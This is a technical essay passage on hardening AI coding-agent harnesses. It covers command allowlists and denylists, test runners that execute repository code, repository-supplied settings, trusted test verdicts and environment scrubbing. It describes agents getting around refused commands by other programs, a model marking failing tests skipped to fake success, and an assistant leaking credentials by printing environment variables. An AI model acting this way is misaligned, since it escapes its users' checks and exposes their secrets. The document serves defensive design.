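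The second premise is that a command's effect also depends on things outside it. The same argument list can have different effects if PATH leads to a different program, the input files change or an environment variable selects different settings. The third is that an agent, or someone who influences it, can often change these things without changing the command, as when the model rewrites `parser.py` and runs the same test again.

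An allowlist or denylist limits which programs start and with which arguments, but what those programs then do depends on everything else they read. No check based only on the command can therefore separate a harmless run from a harmful one.

The first premise is open to objection because a gate may examine more than the command. In some cases, Claude Code does. It treats both `cd` and `git status` as read-only, but asks for approval before running them together if `cd` leads to a different directory, because git can execute code that the new directory supplies. ShellPlan also checks a repository's git settings. A harness can also fix the program's path and supply a known environment. Each check narrows the gap between a command's form and its effect, but how much depends heavily on the program.

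A rule works well for `wc -l parser.py`, which counts lines, if the harness knows which `wc` it will start. The form of the command then determines nearly everything about the run, and the file's content changes little except the number printed. `cat .env` is also read-only, meaning that it changes nothing, but it puts any passwords in the file into the model's input. A rule for commands that read files therefore has to consider which files they can read as well as which program reads them.

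A multi-purpose tool needs a more specific rule. `find` searches for files, but it can also delete them or run another program on each result. Claude Code still prompts the user before those actions, even under a general allow rule such as `Bash(find *)`. Git needs separate rules for its subcommands because `git log` reads history, while `git push` publishes it. Such rules can be sound, but whoever writes them has to know the tool's options and keep up with new releases. Anthropic calls patterns that try to constrain arguments fragile, citing a rule meant to restrict a download tool to one website.

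When a command runs an interpreter, its text shows almost nothing about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses `python3 setup.py` to illustrate uninformative approvals. The prompt looks routine, but a user who accepts it authorizes whatever code the script contains. Test runners have the same problem because they load code from the repository. The rule for `pytest tests/test_parser.py` specifies the command precisely but puts almost no limit on what the run can do.

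The companies that ship these gates largely accept the argument. Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and refers users who need firm limits on file and network access to the sandbox. Docker also warns users not to rely on its permissions as a security boundary for untrusted agents.

### Accidents and approval fatigue

Even if command lists do not form a boundary, one good reason to use them is that most of an agent's bad commands are mistakes. A model that has misunderstood its task writes `git push` in the usual way, so a simple rule stops it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* defends the company's own rules on similar grounds, saying that they let common harmless commands through quickly and force a block or a review on specific dangerous ones.

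An agent's persistence weakens this defense somewhat. After a refusal, agents look for another way to reach the goal, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, also notes. A model may therefore get around a rule without intending to. The wording of the refusal can help. OpenAI's rules have a justification field, which Codex may include in its rejection message, and the company recommends naming a permitted alternative there. If the message explains the ban, the model has less reason to try the same operation with a different program.

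The second justification is that users do not have to consider commands on the allowlist. Chen and Lin, citing Anthropic's account of Claude Code's auto mode, note that users approve 93% of requests. They conclude that people approve almost anything without thinking and that "ask" has largely become equivalent to "allow".

The 93% approval rate alone does not establish that, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 93% of the requests if that share were harmless. Chen and Lin do not report what share deserved a refusal. Other evidence makes their reading plausible, however. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had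 switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt had not given enough information for a real decision.

Users should therefore answer approval prompts better when there are fewer of them. An allowlist reduces the number of prompts, and confinement probably reduces it more. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that letting sandboxed commands run without asking cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. A sandbox also complements an allowlist because it covers commands that nobody thought to list.

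When a user picks the option not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to future sessions anywhere in the repository, and Codex writes approved commands to a file it loads in later runs. This reduces prompts, but users add these rules when they are most impatient. The resulting allowlist is worth reviewing occasionally to remove broad entries and any passwords in commands saved word for word.

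### What 1,709 real denylists missed

If users approve nearly everything, protection depends mostly on the denylist. To find out whether denylists can provide that protection, Chen and Lin examined 1,709 of them, with 13,332 rules in total, from public GitHub repositories that use Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode.

To judge a list, the researchers needed to know what its author wanted to prevent. They could not interview every author, so they inferred it from the rules. For example, one project's list forbids `cat *.env*`, `head *.env*`, `grep *.env*` and three similar commands. All of these print files that hold settings and often passwords, so the list is presumably meant to stop the agent from printing such files. In the study, a list *blocks an operation* if it blocks at least one command that performs it. The list blocks the operation *fully* if it blocks every such command on the machine,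 and *incompletely* if it misses at least one. Operations that a list doesn't block at all don't count against it.

The study covers seven operations on files: reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying, changing permissions and changing ownership. A pipeline called ShellSieve gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the documentation for each program on a standard Debian Linux system and asked which operations the program could perform alone. It then ran each proposed command in a sandbox. To test reading, for instance, it placed a random marker in a file, ran the command and checked whether the marker appeared in the output. The model could try to repair a failed command up to five times. The evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model use.

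For each of the seven operations, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that block it were incomplete. Lists from popular projects did better on some operations, but no group was close to complete. Even a built-in list that Anthropic maintains for Claude Code's auto mode had a gap, which Chen and Lin reported to the company.

They also counted how many programs an author would have to add to close the gaps:

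| Operation | Further programs to block, on average |
|---|---|
| Read a file | 217 |
| Create a file | 98 |
| Write to a file | 97 |
| Delete a file | 54 |
| Copy a file | 39 |
| Change the owner or group | 11 |
| Change permissions | 3 |

Two causes had statistical support. Authors tended to miss less popular programs, which suggests that they did not know these programs existed. Programs that perform several operations were also missed by a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that perform one. Chen and Lin suspected a third cause, that a program's apparent purpose obscured the relevant ability, but their data contradicted this because a short, widely used guide to common commands lists the ability for most of the missed programs.

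More diligence would therefore help only in part. An author could go through the documentation and list every program that reads files, but developers use many of them all day, and an agent could hardly work with all 217 blocked. A denylist most needs to cover the flexible programs, which are also the hardest for an agent to do without.

The criterion is strict because a single missing program makes a list incomplete, even if an agent would hardly ever choose that program. The study assumes an attacker who knows the list, controls the commands and needs only one gap. It does not measure how often a list stops an ordinary mistake, and six rules covering the usual ways to print a settings file may prevent most accidental leaks. However, the results also understate the problem in some ways, because the model can propose only some of the possible commands, a developer's machine has more programs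 than a standard Debian image, and the study leaves out network operations.

### A short allowlist and its fallback

Omissions are easier to notice in an allowlist than in a denylist. If an allowlist lacks a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary question or the agent gets a refusal. If a denylist lacks a harmful command, there is no sign of the gap until the command runs. Writing an allowlist also requires understanding only the programs on it, whereas a denylist has to account for every program on the machine and can become incomplete when a package is installed.

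That advantage depends on keeping the list short and its entries narrow. Ten exact test commands and a few inspection tools are easy to review. An entry such as `python *` or `bash *` allows nearly anything, however narrow the other entries are. According to Chen and Lin, Claude Code's auto mode guards against this by sending interpreters, shells and package managers' script commands to a reviewing model even if the user's allowlist covers them.

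A small denylist is still worth having to prevent accidents with severe, irreversible results. Barbaste and colleagues found that the agent Hermes has twelve patterns for catastrophic commands, such as formatting a disk, which apply even after the user has turned off all approvals. Such a list helps even if it is incomplete, as long as nobody relies on it to stop an attacker.

A command that matches neither list goes to the fallback. Asking for approval is reasonable when a developer is present, but nobody can answer during an unattended run, such as on a build server or overnight. How the harness handles unanswered requests is then part of its security policy. This behavior is easy to get wrong because it can differ between versions of the same product. Unattended runs rejected every command that needed approval in the July 2026 release of OpenCode that Barbaste and colleagues studied, but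 allowed every such command in the November version that Li tested. Before relying on either behavior, a team should test a harmless unlisted command in the exact configuration it plans to use.

Refusing unexpected commands is the best default for an unattended test run. The commands the run needs appear in the project's build file, and any other command is more likely to be a mistake or an attack than a necessity. Docker's agent tool has a "restricted" mode for this purpose, which runs commands it classifies as safe, refuses the rest and still applies the user's own rules. In Codex, the `never` policy removes approval prompts and leaves the agent to do what it can inside the sandbox. A refused command may cause the task to fail, but the log will contain the reason, and someone can add a rule later.

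An agent with an open-ended task, such as finding the cause of an intermittent failure, needs commands that nobody can list in advance. A second language model can review these commands in place of an absent user. In Codex, this reviewer is called Guardian. It receives the exact planned action and a condensed version of the conversation, and returns a verdict in a fixed format. OpenAI instructs it to look for attempts to send data out, search for credentials, permanently weaken security or destroy things. Guardian can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, but it can approve high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorized them, and it must deny critical-risk actions. If it times out or returns something unreadable, the action does not run, and repeated rejections within one turn trigger a cutoff. Guardian reviews only requests that would otherwise go to the user, so it adds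 no delay or cost to actions inside the sandbox.

A reviewing model is not subject to fatigue, but it can make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded an ambiguous request. Text planted to mislead the agent may also reach the reviewer through the conversation. Codex's separate review session seems preferable to a method available in OpenHands, where the agent rates the risk of its own actions, because those ratings are unreliable if injected text has already misled the agent.

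A reviewer should therefore handle only what the rules and the sandbox leave undecided. It can consider more than a rule can, including edits to `parser.py` that appear in the conversation. But the rule check and the review both happen before `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q` loads any code, and much of that code may never have appeared in the conversation.

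## Why an allowed test runner can run any code

A rule that allows `pytest tests/test_parser.py -q` looks far stricter than one that allows `python`, because it names one tool and one test file. In practice the two rules permit almost the same things. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test runner executes code from the repository.
2. The agent can change that code.
3. The gate approves the runner on the basis of its command, whatever the repository's files contain at the time.
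4. Therefore, by approving the runner, the gate approves whatever the agent writes into the files that the runner loads.

Like an interpreter, a test runner runs code that it finds in files. If a user forbids `python -c`, which runs code typed on the command line, but allows pytest, the agent can still run arbitrary Python by writing it into `parser.py` and running the approved test. The ban helps a little because it pushes code into files, where it shows up in the diff (the list of changed lines) and someone can read it later.

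This conclusion is about what an agent is allowed to do, not what it is likely to do. An agent that runs code it has just written is nearly always doing what the user wanted.

The agent's ability to change the code is intentional, so a better harness would not remove it. Rombaut found that every sampled agent that gives its model autonomy can both edit and execute code. Other people can also change the code, through a pull request or a new release of a dependency.

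### What runs before the first test

Test runners and build tools execute a lot of project code before they run any test. In pytest, much of it comes from plugins, Python modules that extend the runner. pytest's *Writing plugins* gives the loading order: built-in plugins, plugins named on the command line with `-p`, plugins that installed packages register, plugins named in the `PYTEST_PLUGINS` environment variable, and finally the project's own `conftest.py` files, which usually hold set-up code that several tests share.

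For the parser test, pytest loads `conftest.py` from the repository's root, from `tests/`, and from any subdirectory of `tests/` whose name begins with `test`. Each of these files can load further plugins, which can load others. Pytest then imports `test_parser.py`, which imports `parser.py`. Naming a single test file limits which tests run, but pytest still loads much more code than that file contains.

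The repository can also add arguments to the command. According to pytest's *Configuration*, the runner looks for settings in `pytest.toml`, `pytest.ini`, `pyproject.toml`, `tox.ini` and `setup.cfg`, and uses the first file that qualifies. The `addopts` setting in that file adds arguments to every run, so pytest may use arguments that the gate did not check.

With npm, the package manager for JavaScript, the repository defines the test command in the `test` script of `package.json`. According to npm's *scripts*, `npm test` also runs the `pretest` and `posttest` scripts if the project defines them. npm also adds the project's `node_modules/.bin` directory to PATH, so a script that calls `jest` normally starts the copy installed in the project. An agent often has to install dependencies before testing, and the install command `npm ci` can run seven more of the project's scripts.

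A makefile can run commands that belong to no target. GNU's *shell Function* describes a make function that runs a shell command and inserts its output into the text. Make runs the command whenever it expands the call, which can happen while it is still reading the makefile, before it starts on `test`. The lines of the target's recipe run later, normally each in a new shell, according to GNU's manual.

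The build step in a compiled language may run code of its own. If a Rust package contains a file named `build.rs`, Cargo, Rust's build tool, compiles and runs it just before building the package, and `cargo test` has to build the package first. According to Rust's *Build Scripts*, Cargo by default runs the script again after a change to any file in the package, and it hides the script's output during normal compilation. An agent that fixes a typo in the source can therefore trigger the script, which may not appear in the log that the harness sends back to the model. The documentation says build scripts should not modify files outside one output directory, but Cargo does not enforce this.

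The configuration of Gradle, a build tool used mostly for Java, is a program written in Groovy or Kotlin. Gradle evaluates the settings file first, then the build file of every project in the build, and runs the requested task last. In an example from its documentation, the settings file and the top of the build file print their messages before the `test` task does. The usual command, `./gradlew test`, starts by running a script stored in the repository.

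| Command | Project code that runs | Options that narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest tests/test_parser.py` | `conftest.py` files, plugins, the test file and everything it imports | `--disable-plugin-autoload` leaves out installed plugins unless the user names them; `--noconftest` skips `conftest.py`; `-c` fixes the settings file |
| `npm test` | `pretest`, `test` and `posttest` from `package.json`, and whatever they start | `--ignore-scripts` drops `pretest` and `posttest` but still runs `test` |
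| `make test` | The recipes for `test` and its prerequisites, and shell calls elsewhere in the makefile | `-f` selects a different makefile |
| `cargo test` | `build.rs` in the package and its dependencies, then the tests and the code they use | `package.build` in `Cargo.toml` can disable the package's own script |
| `./gradlew test` | The wrapper script, `settings.gradle`, the build files, then the tests | None that skips the build files, which define the task |

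None of these options stops the tests, or the code they import, from running. The agent can also change some of the options, because `Cargo.toml` is part of the repository and, as pytest's *How to install and use plugins* shows, a project can set its own plugin options through `addopts`.

### Checking or freezing the code first

A person could review the diff before each run, so that the approval covers the code as well as the command. This works well for catching mistakes when the changes are short. A developer reviewing changes to a parser, for example, will probably question a new line that deletes a directory. But agents rerun the tests after every attempted repair, and a review each time would bring back approval fatigue.

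Reading the diff is less reliable against hostile code. Git normally leaves ignored files out of the diff, and these usually include `node_modules` and the virtual environment, so a malicious dependency doesn't appear. The files can also change between the review and the run, which a harness can prevent by testing a fixed commit in a separate directory. Review makes most sense before the few high-risk runs, such as a run outside the sandbox or one that needs a real password.

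Some teams might prefer to make the configuration read-only, including `conftest.py`, `package.json`, makefiles and build scripts. The kernel has to enforce this, because otherwise a test could rewrite the files that the editing tool protects. The restriction must also cover files that don't exist yet, since even an empty `pytest.toml` takes precedence over all the settings in `pyproject.toml`. Read-only configuration is a good defense against a model that "repairs" a failing suite by loosening its settings. It offers much less protection against hostile code, because source files such as `parser.py` remain writable and pytest runs them with the same authority as `conftest.py`. It also interferes with tasks that add a dependency or a shared fixture (set-up code for tests).

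A harness can also pin the runner and its options. In the narrow test tool described earlier, the entry for pytest could become:

```python
RUNNERS = {"pytest": [
    "/srv/venvs/parser/bin/pytest", "-q",
    "-c", "/srv/config/pytest.ini",
    "--rootdir", "/srv/parser",
    "--disable-plugin-autoload",
]}
```

The `-c` option makes pytest use a settings file outside the repository, so the project's `addopts` no longer applies. Without `--rootdir`, pytest would treat `/srv/config` as the project root. The last option requires pytest 8.4 or newer, and a suite that depends on a plugin needs a `-p` entry for it. The npm counterpart is to start the test program directly instead of through `npm test`.

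Pinning makes runs predictable and prevents some accidents, such as an inherited option making a quick check run the entire suite. It also blocks some secondary routes for hostile code, but the runner still executes the repository's test code, including `conftest.py`. The harness could add `--noconftest`, but many suites keep essential fixtures in `conftest.py` and would fail if it weren't loaded.

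A more ambitious approach is to scan the changed files before the run for calls that delete directories, start programs or open network connections, and to hold the run if the scanner finds one. This may well catch a careless deletion, but it will also raise false alarms, because test suites do all of these things for good reasons. Deliberately hidden calls are much harder to catch, because Python code can choose at run time which functions to call. Rice's theorem implies that no scanner can decide correctly for every program whether it will do a given harmful thing.

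A language model could do the scanning and would understand more of the context. Rashidi describes RedCode, a benchmark with more than 4,000 test cases and 19 language models, in which agents were more likely to reject risky operating-system actions than code with subtle bugs. If reviewing models have the same tendency, they will flag an obviously destructive line more often than a subtle error in a clean-up routine. Current models may do better, but the reviewer still needs to see all the code that will run, including dependencies.

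The remaining proposal is to run only tests that existed before the agent's change. This keeps careless new tests from running and makes the results harder to distort. New code still runs, though, because the old `test_parser.py` imports the new `parser.py`. Old tests can also be dangerous, like the one that empties database tables. For a stranger's pull request, the tests have to come from the project's trusted branch, since the pull request may have already altered them. The rule also prevents a common and useful way of working, in which the agent writes a failing test for a bug and then fixes the bug.

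A test has to execute the code it tests, and none of the five measures changes that. They can reduce the number of files that matter and catch many errors in those files, but the sandbox has to contain the errors they miss.

### Commands and settings supplied by the repository

So far, the user or the model has chosen the command, and the repository has supplied the code it ran. Some harnesses also take the command from the repository. Aider reads `.aider.conf.yml` from the user's home directory, the root of the git repository and the current directory, in that order. According to aider's *YAML config file*, later files take priority, so a project's settings override the user's.

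One of the settings is `test-cmd`, the command for running tests. Another, `auto-test`, is off by default, but the same file can turn it on, and Aider then runs the test command every time the model edits the code. A project can also set a command for linting, which checks code for errors and poor style. According to Aider's *Linting and testing*, Aider lints the files it edits unless the user turns this off.

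The model proposes none of these commands, so a gate that checks only the model's requests would not catch them, and neither a well-behaved model nor a careful allowlist would help. `npm test` is a milder case of the same problem, because the user has at least approved npm.

Such settings are useful because a project's developers know best how to run its tests, and a shared file saves each of them from configuring the test command. A harness can keep most of that convenience by showing the command to the user once, storing the approved text outside the repository, and asking again if the text changes. Aider users can also pass `--config` with a file name to make Aider load only that file.

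When users first start Claude Code in a folder, it asks whether they trust that folder. The question helps only if nothing from the folder takes effect before they answer, and the two patched flaws mentioned earlier allowed that to happen. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) records that versions before 1.0.111 could run a project's code before the user accepted the dialog. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail*, a malicious repository's settings could take effect before the trust prompt in versions before 2.0.65 and expose the user's API keys.

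Rashidi points out that both flaws concern the period between opening an untrusted repository and the user's decision taking effect. During that period, a harness should ignore the project's settings and start no programs that might read them, even routine helper programs. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a related flaw, fixed in version 1.0.39, in which project plugins for the package manager Yarn could run before the user had accepted the dialog.

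Trusting a folder is also a coarse decision. The user answers once, usually before reading much of the code, and a later `git pull` can bring in settings that nobody has looked at. A reasonable compromise would be to ask again when a file that contains commands is changed, because such files change much less often than source code. In an unattended run, the harness should take its commands and settings from the operator and ignore those in the repository.

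### Protecting the test result

Code under test can also affect the result that the runner reports. Pytest handles configuration, collection, running and reporting by calling functions known as hooks at fixed points, and a `conftest.py` can define its own hooks. Projects use them to skip tests that cannot work on Windows, for example, but a hook can also leave out a failing test or change how the report describes it. `parser.py` has no hooks, but it runs in the same Python process as pytest, so it can alter the runner's data in memory.

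Harnesses such as Aider decide from the test command's exit status whether the code still needs fixing. A model told to make the tests pass can get an exit status of zero by fixing the code or by marking the failing test as skipped, because pytest does not count a skipped test as a failure. The model may have a plausible reason to skip the test, such as that it really is unreliable, but the harness would record a success with or without one.

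The results of runs during the agent's work are good enough to guide its next edit. The final verdict, which decides whether to accept the change, should come from a separate run:

1. The harness checks out the last trusted commit into a new directory.
2. It copies in the agent's changes to the source code, but leaves out changes to existing tests, `conftest.py` files and the runner's configuration.
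3. It makes the test files read-only and starts the pinned runner in a new process.
4. It compares the tests that ran with the list it expected, and treats a missing or newly skipped test as a failure.

The new directory excludes files from earlier runs, including `.pytest_cache`, where pytest stores information between runs. The new process has none of the changes that earlier code made in memory. Comparing the lists reveals whether the suite shrank, even if no test failed.

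Tests that the agent wrote can run separately. They are useful evidence, but a person should read them before they count toward the verdict, since a model that has misunderstood the task may write a test that confirms the misunderstanding. If the task changes what the parser should do, some existing tests have to change too. Someone should approve those edits first, and the approved versions become the protected ones.

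This procedure works well against mistakes and against agents that edit a test instead of the code. It does not reliably stop deliberately malicious code in `parser.py`, which still runs in the same process as pytest during the final run. A stronger design uses two separate processes. The first runs the parser on a set of inputs and returns its output as plain data, such as JSON, with no access to the expected answers or the final report. The second compares that output with the expected answers and never imports `parser.py`.

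That separation takes little work for a parser, which turns text into data, but it can mean rewriting much of the test suite for a library with hundreds of functions or a program with a graphical interface. The effort is easiest to justify when the code comes from strangers and a passing result automatically triggers something, such as a merge or a release.

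## Giving the test process a minimal environment

Any code that pytest loads can read every environment variable its process received. In the running example, these include the harness's model key, a cloud key and two copies of a database login. The harness sets this environment when it starts pytest, so it can leave the secrets out without inspecting the code.

### How the harness's key reaches every test

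When a harness starts pytest, the kernel copies the environment strings passed to `execve` into the new process's memory. After that, changing the environment in one process doesn't affect the other.

Harnesses often keep the key they use to call their model in an environment variable. OpenAI's *Environment variables* recommends environment variables for "automation secrets", among other things, and build servers commonly supply keys this way. Pytest doesn't need the key, but it inherits it if the harness's programmer calls `subprocess.run` without an `env` argument.

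In early versions of Codex, commands inherited Codex's own environment, which made `OPENAI_API_KEY` available to everything the model ran. Bolin explained this in the note on the change that ended the practice.

A harness can remove its own key at startup:

```python
api_key = os.environ.pop("ANTHROPIC_API_KEY")
```

Processes that the harness starts later don't inherit the variable. But this works only for secrets the harness is programmed to handle, and it breaks any library that reads the variable later. The database password probably came from the developer's shell settings, and whoever wrote the harness had no reason to anticipate it.

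The `env` argument is also easy to misuse. `env={**os.environ, "CI": "1"}` copies the parent process's entire environment and sets `CI`. `env={"CI": "1"}` passes only `CI`, so pytest starts without a `PATH`.

### A leak without an attacker

An ordinary task can expose these variables. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes a case, reported by the security company NordLayer in 2026, in which an engineer asked a coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token, but the file also held production passwords and logins for other systems. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and its contents went to an external AI service.

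When the assistant then encountered a fresh copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables instead, exposing more passwords. It later acknowledged the leak and recommended replacing the credentials.

The assistant was missing one value and looked in the environment as the next obvious place, though nobody had attacked it or asked it for all the variables. A scrubbed environment would have prevented this second leak but not the first, which came from a file. The account comes from the maker of the tool that monitored the session, and a single case is little evidence of how often this happens. Still, a model debugging a failed connection has a good reason to print its environment, so a harness should be designed for that.

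### Removing patterns or permitting names

There are two basic ways to scrub an environment. The harness can copy its own and remove suspicious variables, or it can start with nothing and add the variables that a test needs:

```python
import os

# Copy everything, then remove suspicious names
WORDS = ("KEY", "SECRET", "TOKEN")
filtered = {
    name: value for name, value in os.environ.items()
    if not any(word in name.upper() for word in WORDS)
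}

# Start empty, then add permitted names and fixed values
PERMITTED = ("LANG", "LC_ALL", "TZ")
minimal = {name: os.environ[name] for name in PERMITTED if name in os.environ}
minimal["PATH"] = "/usr/bin:/bin"
minimal["HOME"] = "/srv/test-home"
```

The harness then passes one of these dictionaries to `subprocess.run` as `env`. `filtered` keeps seven of the ten variables in the example. It drops ANTHROPIC_API_KEY and AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY, as intended, but also TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM, a harmless setting whose name contains TOKEN. It keeps DATABASE_URL and PGPASSWORD, which both contain a password, and SSH_AUTH_SOCK, which lets a process use the developer's SSH keys.

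`minimal` contains only LANG, PATH and HOME, with new values for PATH and HOME. Because HOME points to an empty directory, programs don't load the developer's personal settings by default, but test code can still open the real home directory if file permissions allow it.

Adjusting the patterns fixes some cases but causes new errors. Assay's *Environment Filtering Reference* describes a tool that scrubs variables before it starts a sandboxed process, using patterns such as `*_TOKEN` and `*_SECRET`. Requiring the word at the end of the name spares TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM. But under the usual matching rules, `*_SECRET` misses AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY, which ends in KEY, even though the reference lists that variable as an example. Assay rates its pattern mode as medium security, for trusted code, and recommends a strict mode for build servers and untrusted code.

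Environment variables, like commands, can be filtered with a denylist or an allowlist, but an allowlist is easier to maintain for variables. An agent may need any of hundreds of commands, while most test suites need only a few variables, and those seldom change. As with commands, people also notice gaps in an allowlist sooner than gaps in a denylist. A test that lacks a variable usually fails, whereas a password that a denylist pattern misses may be in a log before anyone notices.

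A permitted variable can still have a dangerous value. If a developer adds DATABASE_URL to `PERMITTED` because the project's database tests need it, the code copies the address and password of whatever database the developer was using, which in the earlier example was the live one. The harness should instead set DATABASE_URL to a fixed value that points to a disposable test database. It is best to copy only variables that are harmless whatever their value, such as the language or time zone.

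Separating installation from testing also helps. Downloading a private package may require a token that the tests never use, so the harness can supply it only to the install command. Codex cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's machines, similarly makes configured secrets available only during setup. Packages can run code during installation, though, so the install token should grant only read access to the package registry.

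### The five stages of Codex's policy

Codex lets users combine both methods in a configuration table called `shell_environment_policy`. The code that Bolin introduced builds the environment in five stages:

1. `inherit` selects the starting set. The value `all` copies the full environment, `core` copies a short list of basic variables, and `none` starts empty.
2. The default excludes remove names that contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, in upper or lower case. This stage runs only if `ignore_default_excludes` is false.
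3. `exclude` removes names that match the user's own patterns, such as `AWS_*`.
4. `set` adds variables with fixed values or replaces existing ones. Because it comes after the excludes, it can supply a test database's address under a name that an earlier stage removed.
5. `include_only`, if it isn't empty, removes every variable that matches none of its patterns, including those from `set`.

The order of the last two stages is easy to get wrong. Vaughan (2026), in *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot*, gives the reverse order, which would protect the values in `set` from the final filter. An example in OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* starts empty, sets two variables and permits only one of them. A similar policy for the parser project shows why the order matters:

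```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "none"
set = { PATH = "/usr/bin:/bin", PARSER_MODE = "strict" }
include_only = ["PATH", "LANG"]
```

The first three stages produce nothing because the environment starts empty. The fourth adds PATH and PARSER_MODE. The fifth then removes PARSER_MODE, which isn't on the permitted list, and it can't restore LANG because `include_only` can only remove variables. A command would therefore start with only PATH and any variables Codex adds itself. In Vaughan's order, PARSER_MODE would remain. OpenAI's current Codex documentation supports the order in Bolin's code. Its *示例配置* (the Chinese edition of the sample configuration) warns that include filters can remove explicitly set values.

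Sources also disagree about the defaults, partly because OpenAI has changed them. The first version of the policy, in 2025, started from `core` and had the name filter on. Later that year, Bolin changed the starting set to `all` but left the filter on, writing that `core` had been "too clever" and that users could control the environment in which they started Codex. An older copy of OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* still gives that combination, and Vaughan describes the filter as automatic. In the current version of the sample configuration, `inherit` still defaults to `all`, but `ignore_default_excludes` defaults to true, which turns the filter off.

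Under the current defaults, the policy lets all ten variables through to pytest. Bolin's argument for the looser starting set is reasonable for a database password, which a developer can leave out of the shell that starts Codex. It works less well for a key that Codex reads from the environment, because leaving that key out of the shell would withhold it from Codex as well as from the tests.

The table compares the example's results under four policies. The `core` column uses the nine variable names in Bolin's original code: HOME, LOGNAME, PATH, SHELL, USER, USERNAME, TMPDIR, TEMP and TMP.

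| Variable | Current Codex defaults | `all` with name filter | `core` with name filter | `minimal` from the Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PATH | Kept | Kept | Kept | New value |
| HOME | Kept | Kept | Kept | New value |
| LANG | Kept | Kept | Removed | Kept |
| PYTHONPATH | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| ANTHROPIC_API_KEY | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |
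| DATABASE_URL | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| PGPASSWORD | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| SSH_AUTH_SOCK | Kept | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM | Kept | Removed | Removed | Removed |

For this project, `core` does nearly as well as a hand-written list. Vaughan also recommends it, along with 13 exclude patterns, among them PGPASSWORD and DATABASE_URL. None of the patterns matches any of the nine original `core` names, so they matter only if someone later switches the policy back to `all`. They would then remove both database variables but leave SSH_AUTH_SOCK.

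A stricter configuration for the parser project starts empty and sets everything:

```toml
[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "none"
set = { PATH = "/usr/bin:/bin", HOME = "/srv/test-home", LANG = "C.UTF-8" }
```

Vaughan suggests the same approach for build servers. On a developer's machine it is inconvenient at first, because the policy covers every command the model runs. Git, for example, will no longer find the developer's name and email address under HOME. A harness with a separate test tool can use the strict environment for tests and a somewhat larger one for other commands.

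In the current documentation, a single `filters` table also replaces `exclude` and `include_only`, and sets each pattern to `"exclude"` or `"include"`. The old arrays are still valid, but OpenAI warns against using both forms in the same configuration layer. Since both the defaults and the syntax have changed, a team that depends on the policy should set all its options explicitly.

### Gemini CLI and Claude Code

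Google's Gemini CLI has a redaction setting that checks the values of environment variables as well as their names. Its name patterns include the three words in Codex's filter, plus PASSWORD, AUTH and CREDENTIAL, and it blocks a few names outright, including DATABASE_URL. Its value patterns match private keys, access tokens in the formats of well-known services, and web addresses that contain a login.

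In the example, these rules remove both cloud keys, both database variables and SSH_AUTH_SOCK. They also remove TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM. The value patterns would matter for a variable such as PARSER_FEED if it held a URL containing a password, because its name doesn't suggest a secret.

Value patterns work best for credentials with a recognizable form. Many services begin their tokens with a fixed prefix, which a filter can find reliably. A database password can be any string, so a variable called PARSER_LOGIN that holds a random password could pass both the name and value checks. Adding more words to the name patterns reduces such misses but also causes more false matches. For example, AUTH also occurs in GIT_AUTHOR_NAME, which sets the author name on a commit.

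Claude Code has a narrower option, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`. When a user sets it to 1, Claude Code removes Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environments of the processes it starts, but keeps them for its own requests. In the example, pytest loses `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` but keeps `TOKENIZERS_PARALLELISM`, which Codex's filter wrongly matches because the name contains TOKEN.

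But DATABASE_URL, PGPASSWORD and SSH_AUTH_SOCK also remain, because they belong to neither Anthropic nor a cloud provider. A user can withhold them by adding their names to the sandbox's list of excluded variables. Claude Code's settings file also has an `env` block that sets variables to fixed values. It can supply a test database's address, but it doesn't remove variables that a test shouldn't have.

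The Claude Code option is a sensible minimum if the main goal is to protect the harness's own credentials. Gemini CLI's patterns cover more of the secrets a developer is likely to have forgotten. But both start from the full environment and depend on identifying the dangerous variables in it. For unattended runs on code from strangers, a short list of permitted variable names is safer than either.

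### Variables that change which code runs

Some variables contain no secret but determine what a program loads or how it starts. A filter for credentials leaves them in place, and in the example PYTHONPATH survives Codex's name filter, Gemini CLI's patterns and Claude Code's scrubbing. Four of them are common:

| Variable | What it changes | Setting for the parser test |
|---|---|---|
| PATH | Where the system looks for a program given without a path | `/usr/bin:/bin` |
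| PYTHONPATH | Extra directories that Python searches before its standard library | Absent, or one fixed directory |
| NODE_OPTIONS | Options that Node.js adds each time it starts, some of which load code | Absent |
| LD_PRELOAD | Libraries that Linux loads into a program ahead of its usual ones | Absent |

Some environment variables can change what an approved command does. Even if the harness starts pytest by its absolute path, PYTHONPATH can make Python load a different module from the one the developer expects, and LD_PRELOAD can add code even to programs that don't use Python.

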